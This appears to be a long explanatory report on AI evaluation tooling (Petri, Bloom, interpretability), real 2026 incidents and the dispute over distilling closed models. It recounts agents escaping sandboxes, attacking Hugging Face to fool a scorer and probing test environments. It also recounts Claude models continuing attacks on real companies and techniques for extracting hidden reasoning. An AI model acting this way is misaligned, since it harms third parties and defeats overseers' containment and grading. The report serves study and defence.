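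For ordinary programming, the benefits of open tests seem well worth some inflated scores. The case for openness is weaker for the hardest security exercises, because people can train a model on them to make it better at attacks. An evaluator can publish the testing software, the full method and a few sample tasks, and restrict the remaining tasks to people who have a reason to use them. But replicators with good intentions will then find it harder to measure their models.

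### Petri: one model audits another

A unit test can show whether a model repaired a program, but not whether it would deceive a user or try to avoid being shut down. To look for such behaviour, a researcher usually has to invent a situation, build fake tools for the model to use and read long conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool, built on Inspect, that uses other AI models to do most of this work. In one scenario, the model being tested advises customers of an investment firm and finds a file saying that new instructions will make it favour high-risk investments from the next day. Another model, called the auditor, observes how it responds.

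| Part | What it does | Problems in the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | Describe each situation and the behaviour to look for, in plain language | Vague instructions produced unrealistic situations |
| Auditor model | Plays the user, invents tools and their results, and rewinds the conversation to try another approach | Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time and misused its tools in about 30% of conversations |
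| Target model | Responds as it would to a real user | gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 often used the wrong format for tools |
| Judge model | Scores the conversation on 36 qualities, such as deception, and quotes evidence | o4-mini underrated worrying behaviour; GPT-5 appeared lenient towards OpenAI's models |

In the first run, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. To reduce bias, it used five different models as auditors and had the same five judge every conversation. Each tested model therefore had 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores.

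Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 performed about equally well and had the best results on most measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic considered concerning. Anthropic used its own tool and ranked its own model near the top, which is a reason for caution even though judges from three companies took part. Kimi K2's trouble using tools also makes its result harder to interpret.

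Some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. Anthropic tested what affected this by changing one feature of the situation at a time. The models tried to report more often when they were acting independently and when the organisation's leaders were involved. But they sometimes tried to report conduct that the documents made clear was harmless, such as a company secretly dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic took this as evidence that the models were partly playing a role in a story.

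The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They average over many situations, most of which test for something else, so a model's deception score does not measure how often it deceives people in real use. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Anthropic recommends that researchers also read a sample of the conversations.

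A target may also notice it is being tested. The auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in a large collection of real conversations, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Some of the invented messages had dates in 2024, which a newer model could recognise as out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognises tests, so Anthropic thought the model's scores in the most extreme situations slightly understated its bad behaviour.

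### Bloom and a new home for Petri

Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour, whereas Anthropic's *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often and how severely a model shows one kind. A researcher describes the behaviour, one model analyses the description, and another invents situations likely to bring the behaviour out. An agent then plays the user and supplies the responses of any tools the tested model calls. One judge scores each conversation, and a second reports on the whole set. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours and found that Bloom's scores agreed closely with their own. Bloom also reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave.

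Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also works on Inspect, so that no AI company would control it. The new version works with Bloom and has an add-on called Dish, which can test a model with its real system prompt and scaffold.

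Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation describes more than 170 scenarios, each lasting up to 30 turns. Running them all usually takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model access fees, but it is still far cheaper than building the tests by hand.

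A judge's score could also serve as a training reward. A developer who used Petri this way might get a better-behaved model, or one that had only learned to get high scores from the judge, and it would be hard to tell which by using the same judge.

### Looking inside a model

Petri only exchanges messages with a model, so outsiders can use it on closed models. Interpretability tools examine how a model arrives at its output, which requires access to the numbers calculated inside the model.

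In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the list of numbers at one point in a model, *h*, into a few recognisable features:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁ × *d*₁ + *f*₂ × *d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. Training forces most *f* values to zero, so a researcher has only a few features to interpret. One feature might respond to French text and another to mistakes in computer code. On the website Neuronpedia, visitors can look up the text that activates a feature, or strengthen the feature and see how the model's answers change.

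Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer in 2025. It diagrams how features influenced one another as a model produced a particular answer, and researchers can check the diagram by changing a feature. Users need the model's weights so that they can run it and record and alter the numbers at each layer. A closed service returns only text, so only its developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can do this.

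These tools cannot replace tests of behaviour. Autoencoders reproduce a model's internal numbers imperfectly, people can misinterpret features, and the first public versions covered fairly small models. Findings from a small Gemma model may not apply to a much larger closed one.

### The July 2026 test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a public benchmark that requires a model to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses for customers (OpenAI, 2026). This is a normal way to elicit capabilities, but it made the tests depend much more on isolation.

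The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service for installing software. They also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where agents gained control of servers and obtained some private data. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in a summary with the same title.

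OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May, during training, staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Staff handling a related outage in July did not understand the significance of that behavior. They rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

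The benchmark also contained tasks that could not be solved as intended, because its creators could not always tell whether a flaw was exploitable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up.

OpenAI first said the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had used ExploitGym's public code to work out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check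 how flags were obtained, so the cheated flags would have counted anyway and the attack gained the agents nothing.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which are good evidence of motive, but the records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Some agents did search for solutions, and OpenAI still called this a primary cause in its later report. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack, because the agents already had them.

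OpenAI also found that attempts to locate hidden files and probe the limits of test environments became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. The training had rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July. Rewarding a result without checking how the model achieved it carries this risk. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that also examine the method and reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

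### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. All six runs used test environments from the security firm Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

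Claude models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In four runs, Opus 4.7 could not easily reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered whether it was on the real internet but decided that the environment was fake because the date was 2026. A newer experimental model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

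Designers of tests like Petri worry that a model will behave well because it detects that it is being tested. At Irregular, models caused harm partly because they mistook a real situation for a test. More realistic tests reduce the first problem, but they could make models more likely to mistake real situations for tests if the models learn that realistic settings are often fake.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The open connection supports this view for the early part of each run but does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Irregular said that dealing with such risks would require closer cooperation across the industry.

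### Containment that a free harness does not provide

A harness such as Inspect can set up a sandbox, but whoever runs the test must still check that it is isolated, including from services shared with other agents. At OpenAI the sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and at Irregular everyone believed there was none, so a configuration setting is not enough evidence of isolation. Anthropic concluded that it and Irregular should have checked every route to the internet before starting.

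Developers also need to monitor evaluation runs. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now expects staff to pause a run after one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic did not discover incidents dating back to April until July, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed them.

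Evaluators should also check the instructions and tasks. Anthropic had not told Claude which systems were off limits, and thinks a clear explanation might have prevented the incidents. Evaluators should confirm that the intended target is reachable and the task is solvable, and give the model an acceptable way to stop if not.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. Such investigations would be harder to arrange for open-weight models, which anyone can test privately. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. A small research group could then combine such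 a model with a free harness and public security tasks, but might have no security team to check the sandbox or respond to an alert at night.

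## 2026: the dispute over large-scale distillation of closed models

The students who imitated ChatGPT in 2023 used tens of thousands of its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting millions of answers from its Claude models through false accounts and training their own models on them. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns.

The US companies and their supporters call this adversarial distillation, but they define it in different ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* applies the term to any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies it only when the new model is for a foreign adversary or a company under an adversary's control, which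 could leave out an American start-up doing the same thing.

The accusers claim that a company's staff used a closed model in breach of its terms, that they trained a product on the model's answers, and that the product owes much of its ability to this training. The published evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

### Four uses for a teacher's outputs

CNAS distinguishes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train its own. The examples in the table are allegations from two Anthropic publications, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026).

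| Use | What the teacher supplies | Alleged example |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | New tasks, scenarios and answers | The phone maker Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model |
| Reasoning traces | The working that leads to an answer | Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to fine-tune its Qwen models |
| Data cleaning | Corrections, and decisions about which examples to discard | Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, put 770,609 exchanges through a Claude-based cleaning process in ten days |
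| Reward modelling | Grades for the student's own attempts | DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria |

Reward modelling can help where automatic scoring fails. A short program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't easily judge whether a model has converted a large piece of software to another programming language without breaking anything. A strong model, the teacher, can judge that instead. The student model then learns from its own attempts, so it may find solutions that the teacher would not have written, although it still depends on the teacher to recognise good ones.

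The four uses also reinforce one another. A model trained with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, so the problem is nearly useless for training. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises *p* to 5%, the chance rises to 56%. A fairly small amount of copied reasoning can therefore make many harder problems useful for training the student. The student's developer can then add the improved model's answers to the training data for the next base model.

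### What each company in the chain can see

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that wants to use it has to go through somebody else. CNAS describes a supply chain with six kinds of participant. The table lists the first five, and the sixth is the Chinese developer.

| Participant | What it can see | What limits its help |
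|---|---|---|
| US developer, such as OpenAI | Everything on its own service | It may see little of what happens when a cloud company hosts its model |
| Cloud host, such as Amazon | Everything on its own platform | Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with model developers |
| Routing service, such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models | Who its customers are | It earns money by handling as many requests as possible and has no duty to identify customers |
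| Routing software that the copier runs itself | Nothing that an outside company could report | No third party is involved |
| Reseller of unauthorised access, known as a transfer station | Sometimes the prompts and the customer's identity | Its business depends on concealing them |

A provider looks for distillation campaigns by examining the content of the prompts, the identity of the account, the network the requests come from and the customer's behaviour over time. Resellers can disguise everything except the content, because it has to reach the model in readable form. They also serve ordinary customers who want help with translation or programming, so the copier's requests are mixed in with theirs. If the copier spreads a campaign over OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each company sees only part of it.

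In February, Anthropic gave an example of how distillation can still be visible in the pattern of requests. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning looks harmless on its own, but it looks suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

US companies could combine what they see, but CNAS says uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows them. It proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes calculated from suspicious prompts, so companies could find matches without revealing what customers wrote. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single letter changes, so the companies would need hashes that are similar for similar texts.

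Detection also risks flagging legitimate users. *Adversarial Distillation*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, acknowledges that customers use all of these methods for innocent reasons. For example, a researcher who runs Petri, Anthropic's free auditing tool, sends a model many artificial prompts and has other models grade the replies. To a provider, this could look much like a campaign to collect synthetic data and rewards.

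### February: Anthropic names three companies

On 23 February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said all three had focused on Claude's reasoning, programming and tool use.

| Company | Exchanges | Some of the evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts shared payment methods and timing, and request metadata (technical details sent with each request) led to particular researchers |
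| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's claims are specific, and it says other companies had seen some of the same actors. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also used the findings to argue for US controls on chip exports, which it already supported. It wrote that Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models and therefore did not show that the controls had failed.

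OpenAI gave a similar account of DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Just Security quotes the company's statement that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts to elicit its model's reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

All three US companies treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April. Such a breach is a contractual matter, but CNAS thinks some of the methods used to gain access, such as fraudulent credentials, are probably criminal under US law.

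### July to September: the focus moves to Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and its strong results renewed the argument. The company denied creating the model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

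Anthropic's September report went much further than its first. It described campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
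| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of who used Claude most heavily. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

Anthropic also made a new kind of accusation, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers presumably did not know that their data was going to an American company. One customer, who Anthropic judged was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Another was working with data from a Russian government agency and exposed live database passwords.

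The forwarding may have had a second purpose, such as giving customers better answers or coping with a shortage of processors. If the allegation is true, some people who thought they were judging Kimi or DeepSeek's models in the summer of 2026 were actually judging Claude.

Counting requests per account often fails to reveal a campaign. Moonshot's forwarded requests came to fewer than six per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. Alibaba's campaign, by contrast, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, far more than a person would normally send.

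A developer can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Anthropic's allegation that SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, trained on Claude transcripts bought from outside vendors. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company. Vicuna's developers showed in 2023 that second-hand conversations were enough to train an imitation, though they used conversations people had chosen to publish.

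On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation, saying it had seen attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its models since 1 July, including 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It linked more than 15,000 users to the activity and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI could not tell whether one actor was behind all the activity, but attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot.

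OpenAI's case is thinner than Anthropic's. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not say how many users had that link, which models they had targeted or how often they had succeeded. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to develop Kimi K3, but gives the release date as 16 July, eight days before the requests peaked. The requests at the peak therefore came too late to have shaped K3 as released, although they could have contributed to a later model.

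Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that K3's development had involved unauthorised use of the latest version of Claude, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. This conflicts with Moonshot's denial, unless the company accepts that it used Claude's outputs and disputes only that they created the model. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

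Some evidence comes from Chinese technical literature rather than from the companies making the accusations. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese research openly discusses imitating Western models by targeting their reasoning. This suggests that Chinese researchers are familiar with the practice, but it does not show how any particular commercial model was developed.

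### How much of China's progress does it explain?

CNAS first cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that even a third of Lambert's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". But a third would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is about one order of magnitude.

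The three companies did not take equal shares, either. If exchanges had the same average length at each company, the estimate divides as follows:

| Company | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4 to 3.6 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 31 to 82 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 118 to 314 billion | 18 to 49 times |

On these figures, DeepSeek had taken less text from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1. Its alleged use in July was much heavier, since 12.1 million exchanges of the same average length would contain between 110 billion and 290 billion tokens.

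Comparing raw exchanges with R1's finished data set also exaggerates the difference. DeepSeek had already discarded incorrect and unreadable solutions from R1's data, whereas a copier would have to filter the exchanges and might keep only a fraction. Some of those exchanges were for grading or cleaning, which produce little text to train on.

A small amount of text can greatly improve a student model, as Muennighoff and colleagues found with 1,000 examples from Gemini. The number of tokens collected in a distillation campaign is a much better measure of the effort behind it than of how much the student improved.

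CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not keep investing in distillation if it did not work. Their continued investment is reasonable evidence that they expected to benefit, though stolen or discounted access may have been so cheap that even a modest gain was worth it. CNAS also cites Chinese researchers, including a Fudan University academic who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". It notes that China's industry for selling expert-written data and training environments is less developed, which gives Chinese developers more reason to take data from American models.

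To measure the effect properly, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS lists what stands in the way:

- The Chinese developers hold the base models and most of the training data.
- The distilled exchanges are scattered over several American companies' records.
- A comparison at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.
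- Copiers keep changing their methods, so a result for reasoning traces might not apply to a campaign that uses the teacher as a grader.

Test scores are inconclusive. CNAS says Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified and lag further behind on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern, because programming skill may be easier to extract. Chinese developers could also produce it by focusing their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

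Small experiments have shown large gains from distillation, but mostly with weak student models and much stronger teachers. A developer whose model is already close to the frontier probably gains less from each of the teacher's answers. Distillation also cannot explain everything these companies have achieved, since DeepSeek developed R1-Zero's reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. Distillation probably made good Chinese models better and cheaper to produce, but nobody outside the companies can currently estimate by how much.

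### What exact reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal experiment on how much more a copier gains from a model's hidden reasoning than from its visible output.

OpenAI trained two copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from what customers normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then tested both students' cybersecurity skills.

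| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | The student with exact traces usually did better |
| After further training, with the largest amount of computing allowed for each answer | The student with exact traces did better |
| After further training, with less computing allowed | The student with visible outputs did better |

These results come from OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report on the experiment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning, but makes the advantage sound more general by saying it persisted at "higher inference budgets".

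OpenAI considers the results a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of offensive cyber skills, but the results only partly support that conclusion. The student trained on the exact reasoning traces did better at the largest computing budget, which matters because an attacker with plenty of computing power might well run a model at that budget. At every smaller budget OpenAI tried, the lead went to the student that learned from only what any customer can see and was then trained further. Both students learned from the same teacher, so the experiment measures what the exact traces add, not what distillation adds as a whole.

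OpenAI worried that harmless-looking programming work might teach a student model skills that also help attackers. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, based on its own research, that a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. Tang and Yang's experiments make this plausible for reasoning, which passed from teacher to student much more easily than facts did. The student would still need to get the specialist knowledge elsewhere, most likely from its own base model.

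### Defences, as measured by the companies

In July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer do so after the companies responded.

OpenAI says it has since made such attempts much harder. It trained its newer models to refuse them, added classifiers that check both prompts and answers, and tightened the technical limits on its service. It then had six models attack the system automatically and adapt to its responses:

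| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% success | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% success | 0.9% |

OpenAI made these measurements of its own product, and both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns. An average success rate can also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. In one case Anthropic describes, a Chinese developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the developer built a larger campaign on those that worked. At a 0.2% success rate, 12,000 attempts would produce 24 successes. The danger would depend less on the average than on whether those successes were accidents or came from techniques an attacker could reuse.

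Safeguards meant for other purposes can also obstruct distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of its Fable model before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards kept degrading the results. It says Zhipu's staff then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If this account is right, the safeguards protected Fable but diverted the copying to other models. The account also bears on GLM-5.3's release, which Z.AI had presented as an example of careful staging.

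Another approach is to show the reasoning but make it less useful to copiers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing a teacher model's words so that a student model learns less from them while the teacher still solves the problems. In one comparison, the method cut the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%, while the teacher's stayed at 80%. Zico Kolter, one of the method's developers, gave these figures in a talk on it. He noted that the altered traces were mostly sensible but contained odd fragments, such as technical computer terms in a problem about schoolchildren's money, and he expected that people could get around the defence by filtering.

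*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some defences which look effective immediately after distillation fail once the copier trains the student further. This agrees with OpenAI's experiment, in which further training removed most of the advantage of having exact traces.

*The Distillation Game* analyses a trade-off that every provider also faces, in which the outputs that help customers most can be the easiest to imitate. A company could protect its model almost completely by giving only short answers without explanation, but few people would pay to use it. Most of the remaining work is therefore closing accounts. OpenAI acts against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable. Klein told CNBC that stopping distillation completely would be very hard, but that slowing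 it was worth the effort.

### Can a test identify a copy?

A provider can tell from its own records that someone collected its model's answers, but it would need the copier's records to see how they were used. Researchers therefore also look for signs of copying in the finished model, using lineage or provenance tests.

When two models' weights are available, a tester can compare them directly. This is a good way to find a developer who has renamed someone else's open-weight model, because a lightly fine-tuned model has almost the same weights as its parent. It does not detect distillation, because a model trained on Claude's answers would have weights resembling those of its own base model. Anthropic also keeps Claude's weights secret, so outside testers could not make the comparison.

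To detect distillation, the tester has to compare the models' outputs. The basic procedure is to give the same prompts to the suspected copy, the alleged teacher and a group of unrelated models, and check whether the suspected copy agrees with the teacher more often than the unrelated models do. Shared mistakes and odd phrases are more informative than shared correct answers, which any two good models should have in common.

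The main difficulty is deciding how much agreement between models is unusual. In an invented example, a suspected copy gives the same reply as Claude to 62% of 1,000 prompts, while unrelated models do so 55% of the time on average. If chance variation between prompts were the only source of error, a gap this large would arise less than once in 100,000 tests. But unrelated models also differ from one another. If their rates of agreement with Claude have a standard deviation of 4 points, the suspected copy is only 1.75 standard deviations above the average, and about one unrelated model in 25 would score as high. Using more prompts would not reduce this variation between models. The tester would need more unrelated models for comparison, and the number of strong ones is limited.

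Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many wrong accusations when most models are innocent. The share of accusations that are correct is:

(copies × detection rate) / (copies × detection rate + other models × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 10 of 100 models are copies, and the test catches 60% of copies and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. On average, it would correctly flag 6 models and wrongly flag 3.6, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. The real rates depend on the test, the models and the number of answers the student learned from. A tester can estimate them only by testing models whose history is known.

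Similar outputs also have innocent explanations. A model can learn patterns typical of another model from web pages or published collections of reasoning traces, without its developer querying the other model. For the same reason, a reply that identifies the model as Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence that its developer queried either one. If the tester uses a company's online service, the reply may also have come from Claude itself, as Anthropic alleges happened to customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek. Running the downloaded weights avoids that problem.

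Tests can also miss a real copy. The student that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's answers did not reproduce DeepSeek's political censorship, so a test based on politically censored topics would have missed it. If the teacher was used only to grade a student's attempts, the student's training data might contain no text the teacher wrote.

The best-known suspicions in 2026 concerned Moonshot's Kimi models and GLM-5.2. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper by eight researchers which suggested that Moonshot may have had a way to obtain hidden reasoning from leading American models. The paper also implicated GLM-5.2. Such suspicions are a good reason to ask the developers for an explanation, but cannot establish which data the developers used.

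A provider such as Anthropic could get firmer evidence by giving suspicious accounts a few distinctive errors that appeared nowhere else. If a new model later repeated them, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. But the model's developer might still have bought the answers from a reseller without knowing how the reseller had obtained them.

Training records would reveal far more about distillation than any test of a model's outputs, and some developers publish them. CNAS notes that Ai2 also used distillation to make Olmo 3. Ai2 released the training data, so anyone can check what the model was taught.

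## Late 2026: how long a closed model keeps its lead

Anyone can measure how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one, regardless of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. This lag limits how long restricting access to the closed model can hold others back.

### Looking back from an open model's score

The usual method starts with the open model. Suppose it scores *S* on a test and its weights become public on day *D*. If the first publicly available closed model to score at least *S* came out on day *T*, then:

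lag = *D* − *T*

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that score. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, and is new to open weights according to UA.News (*Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*). Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

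| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because the lag increases by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The average lag over several months will therefore be longer than the lags on release days.

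The method can also make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January and the next one scores 160 in June. An open model that scores 151 in July is only a month behind by this method, although it is just one point above the January model and nine below the June one. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Both scored about 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

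### Estimates from two months to ten

Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had lagged behind closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about seven points. The two estimates are safer to compare in months than in points, because Epoch likened the earlier gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two models that its 2026 table puts less than three points apart.

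The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below GPT-5's score, and the top is above GPT-5.5's. GPT-5 was released the previous August, and GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error probably raises or lowers all the scores together, so the lag may be less uncertain than the range suggests, but the average lag over several models is still more reliable than the lag of any one.

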